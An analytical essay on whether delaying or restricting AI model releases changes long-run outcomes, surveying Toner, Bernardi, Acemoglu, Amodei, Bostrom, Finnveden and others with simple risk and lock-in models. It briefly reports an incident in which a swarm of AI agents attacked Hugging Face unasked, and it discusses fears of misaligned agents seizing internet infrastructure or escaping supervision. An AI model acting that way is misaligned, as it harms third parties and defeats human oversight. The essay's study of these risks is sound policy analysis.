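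Training the best model in the world gets more expensive every year, but matching any given level of performance gets cheaper once somebody has reached it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. The computing to train it in 2020 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the cost. A terrorist who wants help with smallpox needs only a model above a fixed level of ability, not the best one. Toner observes that a task that at first takes a world-class computing cluster will often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later.

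Toner asks readers to imagine that nuclear technology had developed in this way, so that a bomb needed less and less uranium and less enrichment. At first, inspectors could watch large stocks of uranium and advanced enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more invasive and less effective. She thinks AI, unlike nuclear weapons, does develop this way, at least where the worry is a fixed capability in the hands of terrorists.

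She writes that many supporters of open models end their argument once they have shown that permanent restriction would be draconian and futile, even though the danger remains. She proposes using the adaptation buffer, the time before a frontier capability becomes widely available, to prepare for what attackers will soon be able to do.

For cybersecurity, Toner suggests a large training effort for the companies that run critical infrastructure, defensive software that incorporates each new capability before attackers have it, and plans for recovering from a major attack. For biosecurity, she suggests screening DNA orders, stockpiling masks and other protective equipment, monitoring disease more widely, and developing vaccines that work against many pathogens. Much of this involves no AI. Toner says she is not an expert in either field and offers the lists to indicate the scale of the work.

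There are two ways to lengthen a buffer. Developers can make it end later by keeping new models private, so that openly available equivalents follow months or years afterwards. Toner supports modest delays of this kind. Forecasters can make the buffer begin sooner by recognising a dangerous capability before it fully exists. She praises AI companies for running uplift trials, experiments that measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task such as making a bioweapon. When she wrote, OpenAI had reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. She therefore thought the buffer for that capability had begun, and that work on countermeasures should have begun at the same time.

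The dispute over permanent denial is partly about presentation. When Toner presses advocates of nonproliferation, she often finds that they want to delay open releases by a year or two, stop China from stealing American models and let defenders prepare first, which is close to her own position. She also thinks export controls on chips can limit who trains frontier models, since that takes hundreds of thousands of chips, though they can't stop somebody from putting eight in a basement.

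Old software is slow to repair, which is a problem for both sides. If a water company needs ten years to replace its control system, a two-year buffer ends eight years before the work does. Permanent denial would cover those eight years if it worked, but Toner's argument about cost gives good reason to doubt that it would. Isolating the old system from the internet or keeping a manual backup may be more realistic, since either takes less time than replacing it.

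Toner doesn't claim that her strategy will succeed. A new technique could suddenly turn models that people have already downloaded into much better hackers, leaving no buffer. Very fast progress could also bring several new threats within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil, and she is pessimistic about society's chances in that case. Suppose each threat takes one team of defenders a year to deal with, and a new one appears every six months. The team finishes with the first after 12 months and the second after 24, which is 18 months after the second appeared. Each later threat stays unresolved six months longer than the one before. A fixed delay on every release would then cover a smaller share of the time defenders need for each new threat.

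Her argument also leaves out the danger that people lose control of AI systems. She writes that societies have long experience of adapting to tools that criminals can use, but none of adapting to machines more capable than their makers. She is much less confident that adaptation would work with such machines.

### What defenders can do with the time

Bernardi and colleagues divide attempts to reduce harm from AI into two kinds. Capability-modifying interventions, such as staged release, affect which systems developers build and who can use them. Adaptation takes the existence and spread of a capability as given and reduces the damage it does. They compare the two approaches to climate policy, where governments both cut emissions and build for a warmer world.

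Bernardi and colleagues describe harm from an AI system as a chain. Someone develops a capability, it becomes available to various users, one of them uses it dangerously, an initial harm follows, and that harm has wider effects. Adaptation can break the chain at any of the last three links. For example, a criminal might use a language model to write convincing emails that trick an arms manufacturer's staff into revealing their passwords. The company can make the attempt harder by keeping staff names and contact details private, which Bernardi and colleagues call avoidance. It can train employees to recognise such emails and limit who has access to secret files, which is defence. If the thief gets in anyway, false documents planted on the servers may make the stolen material less useful to a foreign buyer, which is remedy.

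Bernardi and colleagues list several ways to prepare for attacks on infrastructure: better detection of intrusions, networks for sharing information about attacks, spare equipment and plans for rapid repair. Some of these measures don't depend on finding the particular flaw an attacker will use. A spare transformer, for example, helps a town whether a hacker, a storm or a fire destroys the one in use.

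Adaptation can also reduce harm without taking the technology away from people who use it well. Removing a model's knowledge of virology may hinder a bioterrorist, but it also hinders students and doctors. Bernardi and colleagues therefore see adaptation as a complement to restrictions that could eventually make more openness safe. They add that societies adapt spontaneously to some extent, but usually need planning and effort as well. For example, pedestrian deaths in Britain fell partly because people took more care near cars, and partly because of speed limits and road safety campaigns.

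The chain also helps identify which harms matter for the long-run outcome. Society can often return to roughly the path it was on when a harm has a remedy, as when a court orders a new election after a manipulated one. Extinction has no remedy, and perhaps neither does the collapse of a civilisation or a permanent seizure of power. Society can protect itself from these harms only through avoidance and defence, and both have to be ready before the attack.

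### When a few months change the outcome

A hypothetical example shows how delay could prevent such a loss. Suppose a developer reaches a dangerous capability in month 0 and defenders start work at once. They finish in month 12, and from then on their defences stop every attack. Attackers get the capability in month 4 if the developer releases it freely, and in month 8 if it restricts access. Each month that attackers have the capability before the defences are finished carries a 1% chance of an irreversible loss.

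If defenders start in month s and need D months, and attackers get the capability in month A, the period of exposure in months is

E = s + D − A,

or zero if the defences are ready first. With a monthly risk h, the chance of a loss at some point during the exposure is

R = 1 − (1 − h)^E.

If each month of exposure carries a 1% risk of irreversible loss, the eight months of exposure under free release carry a total risk of 1 − 0.99^8, or about 7.7%. Restriction cuts the exposure to four months and the risk to about 3.9%. Attackers get the capability either way, as people who call diffusion inevitable would expect, but restriction prevents an irreversible loss in nearly 4 out of 100 cases.

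| Case | Attackers get the capability | Defences ready | Months exposed | Chance of irreversible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free release | Month 4 | Month 12 | 8 | 7.7% |
| Restricted release | Month 8 | Month 12 | 4 | 3.9% |
| Free release, defenders start 4 months early | Month 4 | Month 8 | 4 | 3.9% |
| Restricted release, defenders start 4 months early | Month 8 | Month 8 | 0 | 0% |
| Restricted release, defenders start 4 months late | Month 8 | Month 16 | 8 | 7.7% |
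| Restricted release, nobody builds defences | Month 8 | Never | No limit | Rises towards 100% |

In this example, a forecast that lets defenders start four months early helps exactly as much as a restriction that holds attackers back for four months, and the two together remove the risk. Delaying the release further would keep the model from the public with no added benefit.

The gain is also easily lost. If defenders start four months late, they are delayed as much as attackers and the risk returns to 7.7%. This could happen if the developer withholds the model from defenders too, or if a hospital puts off the work because it has more time. Giving selected defenders early access, as in Project Glasswing, is meant to avoid the first problem, but it can't by itself make them start promptly.

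If nobody builds defences, restriction only delays the risk. Ten years after the capability first appeared, the cumulative risk would be 68.8% with free release and 67.6% with restriction. After 20 years the figures would be 90.7% and 90.3%, and the gap would keep shrinking.

The first of two important assumptions is that defences do nothing until they are complete. If they instead reduced the monthly risk steadily from 1% to zero over the 12 months, the total risk would be about 2.6% with free release and 0.7% with restriction. Delay would then remove three-quarters of the risk instead of half, because it would deny attackers access while defences were weakest.

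The argument also assumes that attackers are slow or unlucky. If some group were ready to strike as soon as it had the tools, and the monthly chance of disaster were 50%, four months of restriction would reduce the total chance only from 99.6% to 93.8%. Against such a group, a delay has to cover nearly all the time defenders need, and modest obstacles achieve very little.

Halving exposure to harms that society can repair means about half as many disrupted hospitals or stolen files. The long-run outcome changes only if the damage sets off something larger, such as a war.

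### Adopting slowly when the danger is unknown

In the example everyone knows the monthly risk, but people may not know whether a new technology can cause a disaster at all. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman modeled this problem in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023). In their model, a new technology can raise productivity growth in many sectors, but it may also be dangerous. If it is, a disaster happens at a random date and damages the sectors that have adopted the technology, some of which may be unable to go back to the older one. As time passes without a disaster, society becomes more confident that none is coming.

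A simplified calculation shows how this confidence grows. Let m be the initial probability that the technology is dangerous, and λ the chance of a disaster in any year if it is. After t years without one, the probability that it is dangerous has fallen to

m(1 − λ)^t / [1 − m + m(1 − λ)^t].

If m is 50% and λ is 20%, five quiet years reduce the probability to about 25%, and ten to about 10%. A society that waits therefore learns something valuable but gives up the extra output it could have had in the meantime.

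Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that the best policy is to adopt the technology gradually, typically slowly at first and faster later. They also find that a faster-improving technology can justify slower adoption when the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, because society then has more to lose from adopting early. Companies left to themselves adopt too fast because they don't pay for all the damage. A single rule for every sector helps but generally can't produce the best result, because a disaster would do more damage in some sectors than in others.

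The model supports delay when mistakes are hard to undo, but it leaves out much of what makes AI release difficult. It includes one society, whose regulator can hold adoption back, but no rival country that goes ahead anyway and no defenders who can make the technology safer by working on it. It models adoption across the economy, so it applies more directly to keeping a new system out of the power grid than to keeping it away from the public. In the basic version, people learn simply because time passes, however few of them use the technology.

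### Learning while systems are weak

OpenAI has long argued that people learn about AI mainly by using it. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he preferred releasing a series of steadily more powerful systems to making a sudden jump. He argued that a gradual transition would give the public, policymakers and institutions time to see the benefits and drawbacks for themselves, adjust the economy and introduce regulation. It would also let people work out what they wanted while the stakes were still fairly low.

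Preparation also matters in this argument, but wide release is the way to get it. A developer's own testers can't think of everything that millions of people will try. Schools began to rethink homework because students had chatbots, and few would have done so because of a research paper. In the example above, if hospitals take the threat seriously only after they have seen what a public model can do, withholding the model for four months may make them start preparing four months later, leaving the risk at 7.7%.

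A long delay intended to smooth the transition can also make it more abrupt. Suppose a company trains a somewhat better model every six months. If it releases each one, the public meets four modest improvements in two years. If it withholds the first three and releases only the fourth, people have to adjust to all four improvements at once.

Early release helps society prepare for some harms more than others. Bernardi and colleagues distinguish adaptation that reacts to damage from adaptation that anticipates it, and learning from public release is mostly reactive. Reacting works well against phishing emails, because each attack does limited damage and teaches companies what to look for, but the first engineered pandemic might already be a catastrophe. The means of release also matters, because a company that has published a model's weights can't recall them if it later discovers a problem.

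Altman accepted part of this in the same essay. He wrote that the balance between the benefits and dangers of deployment could shift, for instance if deployment empowered malicious actors, and that OpenAI would then change its plans significantly. A developer can release weak systems widely so that people learn from them and still hold strong ones back until defenders are ready. People who agree on that policy can still disagree about when a system stops being weak.

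### "An extra year or two"

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, described technical progress as too powerful to stop, although people could change the order in which they built things and how they introduced them to society. By September 2026 he wanted to change the speed as well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he called on companies to improve their models more slowly, which would slow development as well as release.

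Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because, he wrote, companies were using it to build its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Toner had excluded these risks of losing control from her argument.

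Amodei believes that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong, if developers use the time to advance alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend). According to *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express, he also wants the time used to make day-to-day operations more reliable, test for longer, and study what happens inside models (interpretability). He adds that the public needs time to decide how to use the technology.

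In his view the same time would have been nearly useless in 2023, when some people were already calling for a pause. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying them to learn about the alignment of powerful AI would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. If he is right, society can learn only so much from weak systems. People can learn from an early chatbot how students cheat, but they may learn little from it about how a far more capable agent would escape supervision. A year of delay would also be more useful when the systems available for study resemble the ones people fear.

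Amodei's plan has three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The Indian Express reported that Amodei does not want American companies to slow down alone while Chinese laboratories continue. He would tighten controls on chips and on copying American models, hoping that a wider lead over the next three to five years would make limits easier to negotiate.

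By the end of November, Anthropic had begun to slow its own development in small ways. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reported that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, although Amodei recommended 60 to 90. Even if each wait delayed progress by its full length, gaining a year would take 26 models at 14 days each, or four to six at the longer intervals. Anthropic had also postponed the main training of its next model from November to January. The company said the delay had let it move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This is some evidence that a developer can make use of a short delay. But the count is the company's own, and it doesn't show how serious the issues were or how much closer the work brought anyone to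 aligning a more powerful model.

Other supporters of slowing down disagree about how much time is enough. Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a policy group, want the American government to prepare to slow AI progress without yet committing to it. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, they point out that slower progress could also delay new cures and cheap robotic labour. They recommend measures that would do little harm if the danger proved smaller than AI companies fear.

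Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks Amodei asks for too little. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects it would take many years of slower development to make the risk very small. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, had called a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

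They disagree largely about how long alignment will take (D in the exposure formula). If the remaining work takes two years, a delay of a year or two could cover most of it. If it takes ten, the same delay would still leave at least eight years in which developers could build systems that nobody knows how to control. The delay's value would then depend on whether governments used it to agree on a longer one.

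## The case that the order of access decides who holds power and which rules last

While a developer withholds a model from the public, the developer and its chosen partners can already use it. A delay therefore gives them a lead over everyone else, however defenders use the time. Most leads in business and war eventually disappear. Some people think a lead in powerful AI might last, or that its holder could do something permanent before the lead disappeared.

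Early access to powerful AI could affect the long-run outcome in three ways. It could speed up the holder's research, raise its earnings and increase its political influence, all of which would help it stay ahead. The few actors with powerful AI could write rules that latecomers have to accept. Advanced AI could also help whoever is ahead prevent anyone from ever catching up. If any of these is right, the long-run outcome depends partly on who got powerful AI first, which people who think its spread is inevitable deny.

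### Increasing returns

The economist W. Brian Arthur developed a theory of how small early advantages become permanent. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), he imagines an island where everyone gets a car at about the same time and can drive on either side of the road. Drivers start with no preference, but each side becomes more attractive as more people use it. Once one side gets far enough ahead by luck, everyone else joins it. Nobody could have predicted the winner from the drivers' preferences, and its winning doesn't show that it was better.

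Arthur's formal model has two technologies, A and B, and two types of user who arrive in random order. One type prefers A and the other prefers B, but each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, for instance because experience improves the design. Suppose users who prefer B value it at 10 units more than A, and every earlier adopter adds 1 unit to a technology's value. Once A has over 10 more adopters than B, even users who prefer B choose A, so everyone who arrives later adopts A and its lead can only grow.

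Diminishing returns have the opposite effect. Hydroelectric power gets more expensive as builders use up the best dam sites, so later users turn to something else and the leader's share stops growing. The version published six years later, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), added that expectations can strengthen lock-in, because people who expect a technology to win have a reason to choose it now.

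An AI developer might get increasing returns from its customers, whose fees pay for more computing, and from its own models, if they help to build their successors. Anthropic's 14-day wait slightly slows the second of these. But the leader also faces diminishing returns when it has to bid for scarce chips and electricity. We can't tell from Arthur's model which effect is larger. In that model, nobody owns the technologies or sets their prices, whereas AI companies can cut prices, buy rivals and lobby governments.

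### The Pólya urn

Mathematicians use a game called the Pólya urn to study processes in which early luck has lasting effects. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. A player draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. The balls could stand for customers, money or researchers, each of which attracts more of the same.

If r of the n balls are red, the chance of drawing red is r/n. Red's expected share after the next draw is

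(r/n) · (r + 1)/(n + 1) + (1 − r/n) · r/(n + 1) = r/n.

Red's expected share after a draw equals its share before the draw, so the best forecast of its final share is always its current share. Before the first draw, the forecast is 1/2. It rises to 2/3 if the first ball is red, because the urn then holds two red balls and one blue, and falls to 1/3 if the first ball is blue. The first draw therefore makes a difference of 33 percentage points to red's expected final share, and later draws don't reduce that difference on average.

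Now suppose the urn already holds 50 balls of each colour. An extra red ball raises red's expected final share to 51/101, or 50.5%, while an extra blue ball lowers it to 49.5%, a difference of about one percentage point. The rule for drawing balls hasn't changed, but one more ball matters much less when there are already 100.

Even if the first ball drawn is red, blue still ends up with the majority in a quarter of cases. The urn also settles at some mixture of colours, whereas on Arthur's island every car ends up on the same side of the road. A more general urn, in which the chance of adding a red ball can depend in any way on red's current share, covers both cases. According to *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025), three groups, one of them Arthur and two colleagues, discovered it independently in the early 1980s.

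| Rule for the next ball | Chance of red when red has 60% of the urn | What happens to an early lead |
|---|---|---|
| A fair coin decides | 50% | It fades away |
| In proportion to each colour's share | 60% | On average, it stays the same size |
| In proportion to the square of each share | 69% | One colour ends up with almost everything |

### Gaps that close

In many fields a lead shrinks because followers copy the leader. If a rival closes half of the remaining gap every year, about 3% of the original gap is left after five years and about 0.1% after ten. Even an enormous head start would then have almost no direct effect by the tenth year.

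Real leads probably grow and shrink at the same time. Let g be the fraction by which a lead enlarges itself each year, and c the fraction that rivals then remove by copying. Each year multiplies the gap by

(1 + g)(1 − c).

If g and c are both 50%, the factor is 0.75, and about 6% of the gap remains after ten years. If g is still 50% but rivals recover only 20%, the factor is 1.2, and after ten years the gap is about six times its original size. The gap therefore depends on how much rivals recover as well as how fast the leader improves.

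Withholding a model probably lowers c, since rivals learn less from a model they can't use or study. But it may also lower g, because a company earns nothing from customers it turns away. A developer may widen its lead if it uses the model internally while selling an older one, but probably not if it leaves the model unused.

### Telling the two processes apart

Watching whether the same company stays ahead can't by itself settle whether the order of access decides who holds power. A company could lead for ten years because its early success brought more success, or because it had better researchers all along. *Inferring cumulative advantage from longitudinal records* (2023) proves that for any model in which talent explains a record of success over time, some path-dependent model makes the same predictions, and vice versa.

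The Pólya urn shows why when compared with a coin whose chance of landing red was picked at random, with every value from 0 to 100% equally likely. The chance that the first two results are both red is 1/3 for the coin and 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 for the urn. The chances also match for every longer sequence, so nobody can tell from a list of results which device produced it. An experimenter who could interfere would soon be able to tell, because adding a red ball to the urn makes later reds more likely, while turning the coin over by hand doesn't affect the next toss.

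The best evidence about AI would therefore come from leads that people gained by chance. A developer with more suitable applicants for early access than places could choose among them by lottery. Researchers could compare the winners with the losers for several years after both groups had the model. If the winners' advantage in revenue or research kept growing, AI would resemble the urn with increasing returns. If the advantage halved every year, the benefit of early access would be temporary. Comparing the partners in Project Glasswing with other companies would be much less informative, because Anthropic chose partners that were already important.

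No lottery could include the leading developers, so evidence about them would have to come from unplanned delays that affect one company and not another, such as a late chip delivery or a court order. It would also help to know how much a withheld model speeds up work on its successor, and how much of that gain rivals recover once the successor is public. Results for companies might not apply to governments, which can respond to a rival's lead with export controls or force.

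### Rules written while few people need to agree

Even a lead that disappears in three years could have permanent effects if its holder used those years to set rules. Suppose each developer has a 90% chance of accepting a proposed rule, independently of the others. The chance that all of them accept it is 73% with three developers, but only 12% with twenty. Anyone who wants a binding rule therefore has reason to settle it while the group is small, whether the rule requires safety testing, determines who shares in the profits, or protects the companies already in the group.

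Some early rules last because they are hard to change once people rely on them. Companies design products around a standard, inspectors learn to apply it, and newcomers find it easier to join than to start again. But a newcomer with a powerful model of its own may have no reason to join. An agreement among three developers binds a fourth only if the fourth benefits from it or the others can force it to comply.

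### Bostrom on openness

Well before the current restrictions, Bostrom (2017) considered how release policy affects the number of competitors in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. He was mainly concerned with developers who put their source code in the public domain and publish their algorithms and ideas as soon as they can. This is far more open than giving customers access to a hosted model, but the reasoning applies to any release that helps rivals catch up.

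Bostrom argues that if everybody has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in their computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the frontier. The leader then can't pause for as long without being overtaken. He imagines a safety mechanism that takes six months to design, build and test, and that developers can add only once the rest of the AI works. A company with a two-year lead could add it and still be eighteen months ahead, but a company with a two-month lead would have to let someone else go first to do the same. With many competitors, at least one would probably go ahead without the mechanism.

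Safety may also make a system less capable. Bostrom gives the example of a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer with a comfortable lead could accept the slower speed for a while and use the time to find a better method or negotiate a worldwide ban on the unsafe kind. In a close race, accepting it might mean losing. Anthropic's promise to delay only while it has a significant lead follows the same reasoning.

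The effect of openness on power is harder to predict. Openness makes it less likely that one developer will monopolise the benefits of AI. Elon Musk gave this as a reason for founding OpenAI in 2015, when he said that the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible. Bostrom agrees that openness could help prevent a monopoly, but points out that it also changes which groups are likely to win. If computing power decides the race, shared algorithms favour governments and companies that are already rich, but if the winner needs only one last idea, they may favour a small group that could never have done all the earlier work.

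Bostrom illustrates this with a model that he calls too simple to be realistic. Building an AI takes several key ideas, and researchers find each one independently. Suppose a lone researcher has a 10% chance of finding any given idea in the time available. A team of ten then has a chance of 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, which is 6.5 times as high. If everyone works in secret and needs three ideas, the team is 6.5^3, or about 275, times as likely to succeed. If two of the ideas are already public, the team's advantage falls to 6.5. Openness therefore helps the lone researcher, and whether that is good depends on who the researcher is.

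Bostrom also thinks openness reduces the chance of what he calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This could be a dictatorship or a system in which many people share power and settle their disputes peacefully. He worries that some future weapon might be cheap to build and almost impossible to defend against, and that in a world of many independent powers, somebody would eventually use it. He therefore concludes that the political effects of a closer race are probably negative overall for someone who wants to minimise existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent loss.

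He also sees benefits in openness. Outsiders may be especially useful in safety research, because developers can more easily fool themselves about a system's safety than about its abilities. Companies that expect to share in the gains even if they lose the race have less reason to cut corners. He therefore favours openness about safety techniques and about a project's goals. He thinks openness about capabilities has mixed effects, since it helps society prepare but may make the race worse.

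Bostrom favours openness much more for its short-run effects than for its long-run ones. He thinks almost any increase in openness is desirable in the near term, because software costs little to copy and more people get to use it. His long-run answer depends on whose interests count. Almost 1% of the world's population dies each year, so someone who gives priority to people now alive has a strong reason to want medical advances from AI sooner. Someone who gives future generations equal weight should care more about existential risk, and for that person the most important effect of openness is that the leader loses the ability to slow down.

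A developer might try to get both advantages by publishing freely now and becoming secretive later. Bostrom thinks this could work if the critical stage is still far off, because anything published today would have spread by then. But rivals can't rely on a developer to share the benefits of advanced AI if it can change its mind at the last moment. Starting with openness also gives up an option if becoming open is easier than becoming secretive.

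Bostrom describes his conclusions as tentative, and he doesn't measure how much openness reduces the leader's lead. A company with a wide lead could pause, but it could also use that lead to pull further ahead, and he doesn't show that it wouldn't.

### Could anyone make a society last for millions of years?

A lead that lasts a decade might still fade over a century, but the arguments for lock-in are meant to explain why advanced AI could make its effects last far longer. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman call a feature of the future locked in if it was notably uncertain before a certain time and much less uncertain afterwards. Human extinction is one example, but they are most concerned with values. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, and they argue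 that AGI would make it feasible to keep an institution's values stable for millions of years.

The argument starts from the claim that people could preserve complex values without losing any information. An AGI trained to understand a constitution could answer questions about cases its writers never considered, whereas nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a new technology. Keeping several copies of the AGI would protect it from damage. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of corruption, a majority of three copies will be corrupted about once in 3,400 cases, and a majority of five about once in 100,000.

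The institution would also need AI systems that pursue those values faithfully. Nobody yet knows how to ensure this, but Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution would face an easier version of the problem than today's companies do. Human-level systems would be enough, and they could be slow and expensive, because the institution could forbid faster ones. An AI's goals might still drift as it learned about a changing world, so the institution could regularly reset its systems or run an unchanged copy of the original to judge new situations. It could also stop research that might lead anyone to question its values. Finnveden and colleagues are somewhat less certain about this step than about the others, since they can't rule out every source of drift.

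Finally, nobody must be able to overthrow the institution. Finnveden and colleagues assume that it already has uncontested military and economic dominance. Invasion, the death of leaders, new technology and rebellion have all brought down past regimes. A world government would have no foreign enemies, an AGI wouldn't age, and loyal machines could replace soldiers and police who might otherwise change sides. However, an analysis by Anders Sandberg that they mention suggests that the average dictator would have stayed in power only four years longer without ageing, so immortality alone would not have saved most of them.

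Finnveden and colleagues argue that such an institution would be possible, not that anyone will want one. They accept that most people might prefer an institution they could later change. They note that some stability might be good, for example if it protected democratic voting or basic rights.

### From a short lead to a permanent one

The philosopher William MacAskill goes further and argues that effects of this kind are fairly likely to begin within the lifetimes of people now alive. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), published by the research group Forethought, he responds to the objection that the effects of everything people do, short of preventing extinction, will eventually fade. To answer it, he must show that some events could easily have gone differently, have effects that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's future, and change its value in ways people can predict.

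MacAskill accepts Finnveden and colleagues' argument about AGI-based institutions and adds other ways for early advantages to last. Leaders might live indefinitely, or choose the values of the people and machines that succeed them. Technological change would stop upsetting the balance of power once there was little left to invent. If star systems were much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever settled one first could keep it indefinitely. He compares history to a roulette wheel, on which the ball moves unpredictably for a long time and then settles in one slot.

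A government could hold power indefinitely without having a permanent method of control at the start. MacAskill describes a world government whose leaders can probably stay in power for 10 years. They use that time to secure the next 20 years, then use those 20 to secure the next 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether it works depends on how quickly the risk of losing power falls. Suppose the leaders have a 10% chance of losing power in each stage. They would have a 35% chance of lasting ten stages, or 10,230 years, but they would almost certainly lose power eventually. If the risk instead halved with every stage, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, they would have about an 81% chance of never losing power.

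He expects the initial advantage to come from an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly accelerates its own development. In *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, he estimates a more than one-in-three chance that one starts within ten years. He argues that even a small lead could soon become decisive during such an explosion.

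A constant delay between two rivals can turn into a growing gap in ability. If the leader's capability doubles in the first year, quadruples in the second and grows eightfold in the third, it goes from 1 to 2 to 8 to 64. A rival exactly one year behind has half the leader's capability at the end of the first year, a quarter at the end of the second and an eighth at the end of the third. The rival is still only one year behind, but it might be unable to resist the leader.

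MacAskill gives no measurements to support the claim about small leads. The example also depends on growth continuing to accelerate. If capability stopped at 64, the rival would catch up a year later, so the leader would have to do something permanent with its advantage before then.

### Erosion, coalitions and decay

Rivals of a leading country or company can unite against it. Suppose the leader has 30% of the world's power and everyone else has 70%. If the leader's power triples every year while everyone else's doubles, it will overtake all of them combined after slightly more than two years. Until then, a coalition of all the others could stop it. If both sides grow at the same rate, the leader never catches up with the coalition. The threats of sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues expect would make an early response more likely.

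The leader can weaken a coalition against it by offering each member a reason to leave, and early access to a powerful model could be a very attractive one. If a government gave its allies a new system a year before everyone else, they might gain more from staying close to the leader than from opposing it. The order of access could then affect the outcome through the alliances it creates, even if the technical lead was short.

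Finnveden and colleagues answer the objection that institutions decay better than the objection that leads in AI erode. They explain in detail how a dominant institution might avoid the fate of past empires, but they assume it is already dominant. The American nuclear monopoly ended after four years. A government or company that lost its lead in AI that quickly might never gain the dominance they assume.

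Some doubt also remains about whether locked-in values would decay. One commenter on MacAskill's summary thought that the ability to modify oneself and design new beings would cause instability. Those abilities make it easier both to spread new values and to preserve old ones, so the result depends on who controls them. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky named lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his case for the importance of this century and called his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in* later supplied much of the missing detail, although nobody can test an argument about millions of years.

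A delayed release can matter through lock-in only if it changes who leads, the lead lasts until it becomes dominance, and the winner wants to make that dominance permanent and succeeds. A few months of exclusive access are most likely to have this effect when several developers are almost equal and progress is very fast. If some actors already hold such large shares of computing power, wealth and military strength that a small gain barely changes the balance, the same few months will usually make little difference.

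Even a developer sure that its decision would have lasting effects would need to know which order of access was better. In *Clopen AI*, a commentary on the openness debate, Krakovna (2016) wrote that many people had good reason to fear concentrating the power to create AGI and determine its values. Bostrom's argument for preserving the leader's margin assumes that the leader will use it to make AI safer. If the leader were reckless or tyrannical, the same margin would be a reason to help its rivals catch up.

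## The case that restricted access entrenches those who have it

Some opponents of restricted access agree that it can change the long-run outcome, and object to it for that reason. They expect it to give a few companies and governments an advantage that nobody can later take away. A developer that restricts a model decides who is trustworthy enough to use it, and everyone it turns down has to compete without it.

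### Howard's argument for broad access

Jeremy Howard of fast.ai, a group that teaches machine learning, made this case in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He was responding to a white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for developers of the most capable models. His target was regulation, but most of his reasoning also applies to a company that voluntarily restricts a model.

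Howard argues that nobody can make a general-purpose model safe for every use, just as no manufacturer could make a computer that can't be used to send a blackmail threat. A developer that wants to rule out misuse must therefore keep the model to itself and offer the public only a narrow, filtered service. But people with the full model can do far more with it than the service allows, such as retraining it on their own data, studying and altering its weights, and using it to build a better model sooner, which widens their advantage.

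He then asks what ambitious people would do about such a gap. Large companies and governments could train their own models, since GPT-4 had cost perhaps $100 million. Criminals could steal one, or bribe an employee to copy it. Only people who could not afford to train a model and were unwilling to steal one would be limited to the filtered service.

Howard calls attempts to control models futile, but he also fears that such attempts would concentrate power. Both can be true if models leak to some people and not to others. Anthropic had a small leak on the day it announced Mythos Preview. Members of a private online group gained access with the credentials of someone who worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, and reportedly used the model to build simple websites. Anthropic hosted the model and could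 cut them off, but the group had access before most of the world's banks and hospitals did.

Howard would rather regulate what people do with AI. He suggests holding users liable for harm, securing sensitive equipment such as DNA printers, and requiring disclosure when anyone connects AI to critical infrastructure. He expects most people to use powerful models to create and protect, and wants experts everywhere to have full access so they can find and counter threats. He had already argued with Seth Lazar and Arvind Narayanan, in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology.

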